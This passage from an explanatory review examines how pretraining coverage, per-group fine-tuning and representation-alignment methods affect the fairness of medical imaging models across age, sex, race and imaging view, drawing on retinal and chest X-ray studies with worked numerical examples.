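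Alloula and colleagues tested LoRA on X-rays but didn't fully fine-tune the same model for comparison, so their experiment doesn't show where LoRA falls between the other two methods.

### Scarce in pretraining

Pretraining coverage may matter more than the fine-tuning method. *BREEDS* trained a ResNet-50 only on the seen kinds in Living-17, and it was 58.2% accurate on the unseen ones. Kumar and colleagues used the same type of network, but started from one pretrained on ImageNet photographs without labels. Living-17's photographs also come from ImageNet, so the pretraining data probably included the unseen kinds. Accuracy on those kinds was 77.8% after full fine-tuning and 82.2% after training only a new last layer. The larger amount of pretraining data could explain part of this gain.

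In *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of coverage by pretraining models on photographs of patients' retinas, at the back of the eye, from either Moorfields Eye Hospital in London or a diabetes prevention programme in Shanghai. Each set had 904,170 unlabelled images, and the pretraining procedure was identical. The London patients were 69 years old on average and ethnically mixed, while the Shanghai patients were 47 on average and all Chinese.

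The origin of the pretraining data made little difference. After fine-tuning on Shanghai patients, the two models performed about equally well in all 12 comparisons. On London patients, the London model was significantly better in three of 12, all for predicting strokes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that stroke prediction depends on subtle features of the blood vessels, while the eye diseases they tested cause more obvious damage.

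The results by age were different. The table shows each age group's share of the pretraining data and which model was better at detecting diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in London patients. Both models had a new last layer.

| Age | Share of London data | Share of Shanghai data | Better model (difference in AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 1.5% | 27.9% | Shanghai (0.073) |
| 40 to 70 | 46.7% | 68.5% | About equal |
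| Over 70 | 51.8% | 3.6% | London (0.047) |

Each model did better on the age group that was more common in its pretraining data. The sites also differ in their cameras and rates of eye disease, but a general advantage for one site would not produce opposite results for young and old patients.

To test age more directly, the team replaced about a third of the London images with 300,000 synthetic images matched to the ages of young Shanghai patients. This significantly improved detection of diabetic retinopathy in young patients, both when the whole model was fine-tuned and when only a new last layer was trained. The amount of pretraining data stayed the same, so the gain didn't come from a larger dataset.

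There was no such pattern for ethnicity, even though the Shanghai data included no White or Black patients. The Shanghai model sometimes did better on these patients than the London model. For macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, its AUC on White patients was 0.111 higher in one comparison. The results for women did not follow their share of the pretraining data either.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much the groups differ. Age groups differed clearly in blood vessel measurements and in two-dimensional maps of the models' representations, while differences by sex and ethnicity were smaller or less consistent. Their explanation extends the idea behind the latent separation hypothesis to pretraining, but the team judged the maps by eye and didn't compare patients with the same diagnosis. A numerical distance between datasets predicted which model would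 do better on some public collections of retinal images but not on others.

The significance tests compare five fine-tuning runs on the same test patients, so they account for random variation in training but not in which patients were in the test set. This makes the size of the differences uncertain, especially for small groups. Still, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found a similar contrast between age and sex in another collection of retinal images, where the rate of missed disease differed by 43 percentage points between two age groups and by three points between men and women.

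These results concern groups that were scarce or absent in pretraining but present in fine-tuning. The London fine-tuning data included several ethnic groups, so labelled images may have made up for their absence from the Shanghai pretraining data. Researchers could run a stricter test with the same two models by leaving patients under 40 out of the fine-tuning data for both. The difference between the models would then show how much pretraining coverage helps a group with no labelled examples.

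### A London model on Brazilian patients

RETFound, an earlier retinal model, learned from 904,170 photographs, about 90% of them from Moorfields and none from South America. In 2024, Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues, in *Does Data-Efficient Generalization Exacerbate Bias in Foundation Models?*, fine-tuned it to detect diabetic retinopathy in Brazilian patients. They compared it with a network of the same design trained from scratch, using about 850 training images or a random part of them:

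| Share of training images | AUC, RETFound | AUC, from scratch | RETFound's AUC gap between age groups | RETFound's AUC gap between sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.917 | 0.653 | 0.075 | 0.041 |
| 75% | 0.865 | 0.631 | 0.164 | 0.006 |
| 50% | 0.813 | 0.628 | 0.139 | 0.002 |
| 25% | 0.689 | 0.607 | 0.240 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.536 | 0.567 | 0.088 | 0.024 |

Pretraining on patients from other continents clearly helped. RETFound did better with a quarter of the Brazilian images than the other network did with all of them. But RETFound still needed local labels, since with about 85 images its performance was close to chance.

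Queiroz and colleagues conclude that less fine-tuning data makes the model less fair across age groups. The gap between age groups grew overall as the data shrank to 25%, but not steadily. At 10%, the gap was small because the model performed poorly on every group. The youngest and oldest groups were also small, so a few patients could change these figures a lot.

The study can't show whether the lack of South Americans in pretraining did any harm, because a large network trained from scratch on 850 images is a weak comparison. A retinal model pretrained on Brazilians would be a better one. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Quest to build the first medical AI foundation model* describes a project that could help, a version of RETFound pretrained on patients from around the world. The Chinese University of Hong Kong, a partner in the project, lists South America among the regions covered.

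### Fine-tuning on one group alone

A hospital could also adapt a pretrained model separately to each group of patients. In *Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, a York University thesis, Parkhimchyk (2026) compared this with fine-tuning on all patients together. The main experiment used about 467,000 training chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, only 6% of them from Asian patients. Parkhimchyk tested full fine-tuning, last-layer fine-tuning and prompt tuning, which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and adds a small set of trainable numbers to the input.

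Fine-tuning only on White patients, the largest group, never lowered AUC for them by more than one point compared with fine-tuning on everyone's data. The losses were larger for Black patients and largest for Asian patients, whose own training set was 17 times smaller than the combined one. Losses were smaller when the model had been pretrained on chest X-rays instead of everyday photographs. When only a new last layer was trained, using one group's data gave almost the same results for that group as using everyone's, but AUC was lower overall.

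E2VPT, a form of prompt tuning, came close to matching the results of training on the combined data, even for Asian patients. Starting from two models pretrained on photographs, it performed only about 1% worse and cut training time from 47.8 hours to 5.1. Data from other groups therefore added little for Asian patients once the model had about 28,000 images of their own. This is the reverse of zero-shot transfer, and it doesn't show how a model would perform on Asian patients without any of those images.

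A second experiment comes closer to measuring allocation sensitivity, because every training set had 1,000 X-rays. The mixed set had 250 from each of four groups, so training on a single group raised its allocation from 25 to 100%. This tended to improve performance on Asian and Black patients, but performance on White patients tended to be better with the mixed set. E2VPT was the best method overall, and full fine-tuning was often the worst, probably because it overfitted to so few images.

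The gains for Asian and Black patients seem to conflict with the flat line for race that Alloula and colleagues found in MIMIC-CXR. Training set size may be one reason, since they used over 22,000 images and found slightly steeper slopes with fewer. They also compared White patients with all others and tested only for fluid, while Parkhimchyk separated Asian from Black patients and averaged over 14 labels. Chance could also explain some of the difference, since Parkhimchyk estimated error by resampling the test patients, which doesn't account for which 1,000 X-rays were in the training set.

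## Forcing subgroups to look alike inside the model

Side and frontal X-rays lie far apart in a model's representations, and leaving one view out of fine-tuning lowers accuracy on it. The separation could cause the drop in accuracy, or the differences between the views could cause both. If the separation is the cause, making the groups more alike inside the model should reduce the drop in accuracy from leaving one of them out.

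### A penalty on the distance between group averages

Alloula and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays by changing the first round of training, which included labelled images from both groups. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda D$$

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} (m_{1y} - m_{0y})^{\top} S^{-1} (m_{1y} - m_{0y})$$

The terms have these meanings:

- $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss for detecting fluid.
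- $m_{1y}$ and $m_{0y}$ are the two groups' average representations, calculated from the X-rays with label $y$ in each small batch of training images.
- $S$ describes how much the numbers in the representation vary, so $D$ measures distance in standard deviations. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, here averaged over X-rays with and without fluid. For a single number with averages of 3 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it is $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$.
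- $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The team used 0.01 because $D$ was typically around 100, which gave the two parts of the loss about equal weight.

They then fine-tuned the model at different allocations as before. The table gives averages over five attributes that had separated the X-rays strongly (view, procedure, orientation, support devices and age):

| First round of training | TV between groups | Overall accuracy | Change in a group's accuracy across allocations |
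|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.995 | 79.4% | 1.0 points |
| With the penalty | 0.87 | 73.7% | 0.0 points |

The penalty made the groups more alike and allocation stopped mattering, as the latent separation hypothesis predicts. But removing a one-point sensitivity to allocation lowered overall accuracy by 5.7 points, from 79.4% to 73.7%. A hospital with no side views would probably do better with the ordinary model, which would lose only about a point.

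The lower accuracy also makes the result hard to interpret. A model that has learned less about fluid may respond less to any change in its fine-tuning data, regardless of the distance between the groups. One control would apply the same penalty to two random groups. Another would stop ordinary training early, when accuracy reaches 73.7%. If allocation stopped mattering in those models too, the reduced separation would not explain the result.

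The theorem on similar representations can't explain the result either. With a TV of 0.87, its upper limit on the change in a group's accuracy is at least 174 percentage points, but accuracy can't change by more than 100. The TV values also can't be the same kind of average as those in the team's other X-ray experiments, most of which were far lower, so they were probably calculated differently.

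At a TV of 0.87, the groups are still easy to tell apart. Given equal numbers from each group, all with the same diagnosis, the best possible classifier would identify the group correctly 93.5% of the time. But near its maximum, TV changes little even when the groups move much closer together. If the groups formed two bell curves of equal width, a fall from 0.995 to 0.87 would mean that the distance between their centres had shrunk from 5.6 to 3.0 standard deviations. The penalty may therefore have changed the representation more than the 13% fall in TV suggests.

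Matching averages doesn't make distributions match, as Alloula and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that every frontal X-ray with fluid has the value 1, while half the side views with fluid have the value 0 and half have the value 2. Both averages are 1, so the penalty is zero, but the total variation distance is 1.

The small batches are another problem, because the averages of two identical groups would differ by chance. In a batch of 128 X-rays with typical rates of fluid and groups of equal size, chance alone would make $D$ about 90 if a representation has 1,024 numbers, each scaled by its standard deviation. The penalty may therefore have acted partly on noise, which could explain some of the lost accuracy.

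### When removing group information can help

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, studied methods that remove information about a patient's group from the representation. They divide the contents of an image into features of the disease and features of the group. Group features help to predict the label when the training data contain one of three differences:

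- **Presentation:** the disease looks different. Doctors might diagnose women later, for example, so that their X-rays show more advanced disease.
- **Prevalence:** the disease is more common in one group.
- **Annotation:** doctors label the same condition differently in the two groups.

Jones and colleagues prove that removing group information can't be both effective and harmless if the model is used on the same kind of data it was trained on. They call removal effective if it takes out information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if it loses nothing useful for prediction. The argument has three steps:

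1. If group features add nothing to the disease features, a well-trained ordinary model ignores them. There is then nothing to remove.
2. If they do add something in the training data, they add the same thing in test data of the same kind. Removing them then loses useful information.
3. Removal can therefore be effective and harmless only if group features help in training but stop helping when the model is in use.

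In the chest X-ray archive, about 20% of women's images and 25% of men's show fluid. If an unclear shadow is 3.5 times as common in X-rays with fluid as in those without it, the probability of fluid is 47% for a woman with the shadow and 54% for a man, so the best diagnosis depends on sex. A model without that information will make more mistakes on patients from the same hospital. But if the difference in rates came only from how the archive was assembled, relying on it would cause errors elsewhere, and removing information about sex could help.

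Step 1 assumes that ordinary training ignores irrelevant features. Jones and colleagues note that this assumption can fail when a model has too little training data. Removal might then help even without a change in the data, by preventing the model from learning accidental patterns. This could matter when the fine-tuning set is small.

They tested the theory on chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina, using 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. In each training set, they left one group's data unchanged and altered the data for half the diseased patients in the other. They blurred those patients' images to create a difference in presentation, removed the patients to create a difference in prevalence, or labelled them healthy to create a difference in annotation. The test images were unaltered. To remove group information from the main network, they trained it against a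 second network that learned to identify the group, much like the remedy for purple digits.

Over 660 training runs, removing group information helped the altered group only when the groups differed in presentation and the group was easy to identify from the images. It brought little benefit with the other two differences. In datasets where the group was hard to identify, it lowered accuracy for both groups. Jones and colleagues suggest that group and disease features are more entangled in those datasets, so removing the group features also damages the disease features. A method that aligns groups separately within each label gave the same pattern.

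The success with blurred images fits the theory. In training, blur was a sign of disease in one group, but it was absent from the test images, while the real signs of disease were the same throughout.

These training sets included all the groups. A hospital with X-rays of only men would need at least some unlabelled X-rays of women to use such a method. Similarly, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei couldn't have directly trained a network to ignore the difference between light and dark skin using only images of light skin.

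### Adding and erasing information about race

Removal methods assume that performance gaps arise because a model encodes the patient's group. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *FRAME*, an earlier version of their study of race and chest X-ray classifiers, by directly altering the models' representations. They used 36 pretrained models and 702,206 medical images, including 650,207 chest X-rays from six sources.

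They first estimated how large a gap chance alone would produce. The usual measure is the best group's AUC minus the worst group's, which can't be negative and grows when groups are small. The team simulated models that were equally good for every group, using the real numbers of patients. For race, the simulated models had a typical gap of 0.034, while the observed gap was 0.082. For the typical combination of model and finding, chance accounted for 41% of the race gap and 22% of the age gap.

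To test what causes the rest, they made two kinds of change to the representations from RAD-DINO, the X-ray model that Gupta and colleagues also studied. They retrained the last layer after each change and averaged the results over three findings:

| Representation | AUC of a probe for race | Gap in disease AUC between racial groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.866 | 0.077 |
| Race made easier to read | 0.942 | 0.077 |
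| Disease information removed from some groups | higher than the original | 0.118 |

To make race easier to read, the team shifted the largest group's representations one way and the other groups' the opposite way, along an axis unrelated to the disease. The gap stayed the same, but this is little evidence that encoding race does no harm, because the result was almost guaranteed. Every member of a group moves by the same amount, so if the last layer is unchanged, their scores all shift equally. If three members score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, adding 0.1 to each leaves their order unchanged, and AUC within a group depends only on order. Only retraining the last layer could have changed the gap.

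The shift could still affect diagnosis. With a threshold of 0.55, the model now flags the woman whose score rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A model that uses race in this way would wrongly flag more healthy people in one group without any change in AUC, so the experiment doesn't rule out that encoded race causes gaps in error rates.

For the other change, the team removed up to 256 of the representation's 768 dimensions from every group except the largest, choosing those that carried information about the disease. The gap rose by about half, and overall AUC fell by 0.035. Losing this information would be expected to make diagnosis worse, but the experiment illustrates how an alignment method could do harm if it made groups more alike by discarding signs of disease that matter more in one of them.

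The result did not hold for a second X-ray model, where removing 256 dimensions only reduced the race gap from 0.106 to 0.103. Overall AUC did not change, so the remaining dimensions must have held enough information about the disease. Four of the six sources don't record race, and Lotfinia and colleagues put all patients from those four in a group called "other", so part of the gap may be a difference between hospitals.

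The team also tried erasing race with LEACE, a method that removes whatever a linear probe could use to identify the group. LEACE reduced the probe's typical AUC from 0.812 to 0.502, which is chance level, but a more flexible classifier could still predict race with an AUC of 0.755. The race gap fell by 0.012 and the AUC for disease fell by 0.030, so the loss was larger than the gain, as in Alloula and colleagues' experiment. Repeating pretraining with a different random starting point also changed the gap by a median of 0.012, so the gain was no larger than ordinary variation between runs.

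Training against a second network that predicts race did worse. It reduced the gap by 0.005 but lowered the AUC for disease by 0.067 and widened the differences in error rates. Giving each group its own threshold narrowed those differences, by 0.075 for the share of disease detected and 0.069 for false alarms, without affecting AUC. But a hospital can't choose a threshold for an absent group until it has some labelled images from that group.

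Better pretraining helped the worst-performing groups more than any fairness method did. Pretraining on X-rays paired with their written reports raised the lowest group's AUC by about 0.05 over pretraining on images alone, although it narrowed the gap between groups only slightly. A better model can therefore help a group even if membership in that group is still easy to identify from the model's representations.

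### Fairness at the next hospital

Lotfinia and colleagues compared ten models and found no clear relationship between the race gap in AUC and how easily a probe could read race from a model. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, however, reports a strong relationship between demographic encoding and unfair error rates. The researchers trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR with different methods and settings, then trained a new last layer on each model's representations to predict age, race or sex. Among the models with ordinary training, those that encoded the attribute more strongly had larger gaps between groups. The correlations ranged from 0.59 for sex when the task was detecting collapsed lungs to 0.82 for age when the task was deciding whether an X-ray was normal.

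The choice of measure may explain much of the disagreement. This study measured gaps in error rates at a fixed threshold, which change if a model raises or lowers all of a group's scores. Lotfinia and colleagues mainly compared AUC, which such a shift doesn't affect. The correlation between encoding and fairness doesn't show that one causes the other, since a training setting could affect both.

In the study, the rate at which ordinary models missed enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Methods that trained the model not to encode age, or that gave more weight to the group with the highest loss, closed this gap with little reduction in AUC. This result is better than the one in *FRAME*, perhaps because these methods could change the whole network, while Lotfinia and colleagues applied theirs to fixed representations.

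But the gains often failed to carry over to other hospitals. The researchers compared fairness on MIMIC-CXR with fairness on X-rays from elsewhere for 16 combinations of disease and attribute. For fluid and age, the correlation was 0.98, so the models that were fairest at the first hospital were also fairest at the others. For collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50. The correlation was negative in five combinations, and positive but below 0.5 in three more.

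Jones and colleagues' theory suggests that this happens because removing group information corrects for the misleading clues in one training set, and another hospital may have different ones. The study nevertheless found that models encoding less demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals. Choosing a model that encodes little demographic information may therefore work better than choosing one with a small gap between groups on patients like those it was trained on, although neither criterion measures performance on a group missing from fine-tuning.

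### Choosing what to align

Aligning the groups that show a performance gap can miss its cause. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from X-rays. Following up on experiments in which Weng and colleagues cropped the images to remove the breasts, Olesen and colleagues found that chest drains and heart-monitor wires appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays, and that the model used them as signs of disease. The model did equally well on both sexes once the test data were balanced for these objects, so making men and women look alike inside the model would have targeted the wrong difference.

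The 2025 study recreated this situation in four datasets and tested four methods for reducing bias, including one that aligns groups within each label. The results depended heavily on which groups the team gave the methods, and some choices did worse than using no method.

The effect of alignment also depends on which label the model is trained to predict. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) took representations that other methods had made fair while learning to predict one label, and tested them on unrelated labels. They performed much worse on these, and in some cases the predictions were less equal between groups than those from ordinary representations. A hospital that aligned a model while training it to detect fluid therefore cannot assume the alignment will help with fractures.

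Making outputs equal across groups is no safer on its own. When Ezeakunne and colleagues added penalties on differences between groups to a small version of their deepfake detector, it learned to flag every face as fake. Its false alarm rate was 100% in every group, so it was useless despite treating the groups equally. They prevented this by adding the penalty on predictions that rescaling could improve. The resulting detector had an AUC of 98.3%, and its largest gap between groups was 6.5 points. This approach aims for a classifier that works in every group, even if the groups remain easy to tell apart inside the model.

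### The same signs or different signs

Alignment should help most when the same features indicate the label in both groups and the groups differ in some irrelevant way. Suppose a model represents each X-ray by one number. On a fixed machine, the number is 3 for patients with fluid and 1 for patients without it. A portable machine produces brighter images, which adds 4 to every number:

| Machine | Without fluid | With fluid | Without fluid, after alignment | With fluid, after alignment |
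|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Portable | 5 | 7 | 0.52 | 2.52 |

A hospital that fine-tunes on the fixed machine alone might diagnose fluid above a threshold of 2, which would label every portable X-ray as having fluid and give a balanced accuracy of 50%. To align the groups, the hospital can subtract the difference between their averages from each portable X-ray's value, which requires only unlabelled portable X-rays. In MIMIC-CXR, fluid appears in 11% of X-rays from fixed machines and 35% from portable ones. At those rates, the averages are 1.22 and 5.70, so the hospital subtracts 4.48. This is slightly too much, because part of the difference comes from the higher rate of fluid in portable X-rays, but the threshold of 2 now classifies them all correctly.

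Alignment can destroy information when one group shows signs that the other doesn't. Suppose that 60% of patients with fluid have a large amount, visible from the front and the side, and 40% have a small amount, visible only from the side. A good model with no false alarms would detect 60% of cases from the front and all of them from the side, so its balanced accuracy would be 80% on frontal images and 100% on side views.

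Suppose training forces the two views to have exactly the same distribution of representations within each label. Any last layer must then be equally accurate on both views. No model can exceed 80% on frontal images, because flagging the hidden cases would mean flagging healthy patients who look the same, so accuracy on side views can't exceed 80% either. To make the views match, the model has to discard the sign that made side views more informative. Opinion polls are a more extreme case because the correct answer itself depends on the group.

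The aligned model has one advantage if side views are missing from fine-tuning. A last layer that is 80% accurate on frontal images will also be 80% accurate on side views, while without alignment its accuracy on side views could be anywhere from very low to perfect. But matching the views within each label requires side views with known diagnoses, and a hospital that has those could use them for fine-tuning instead.
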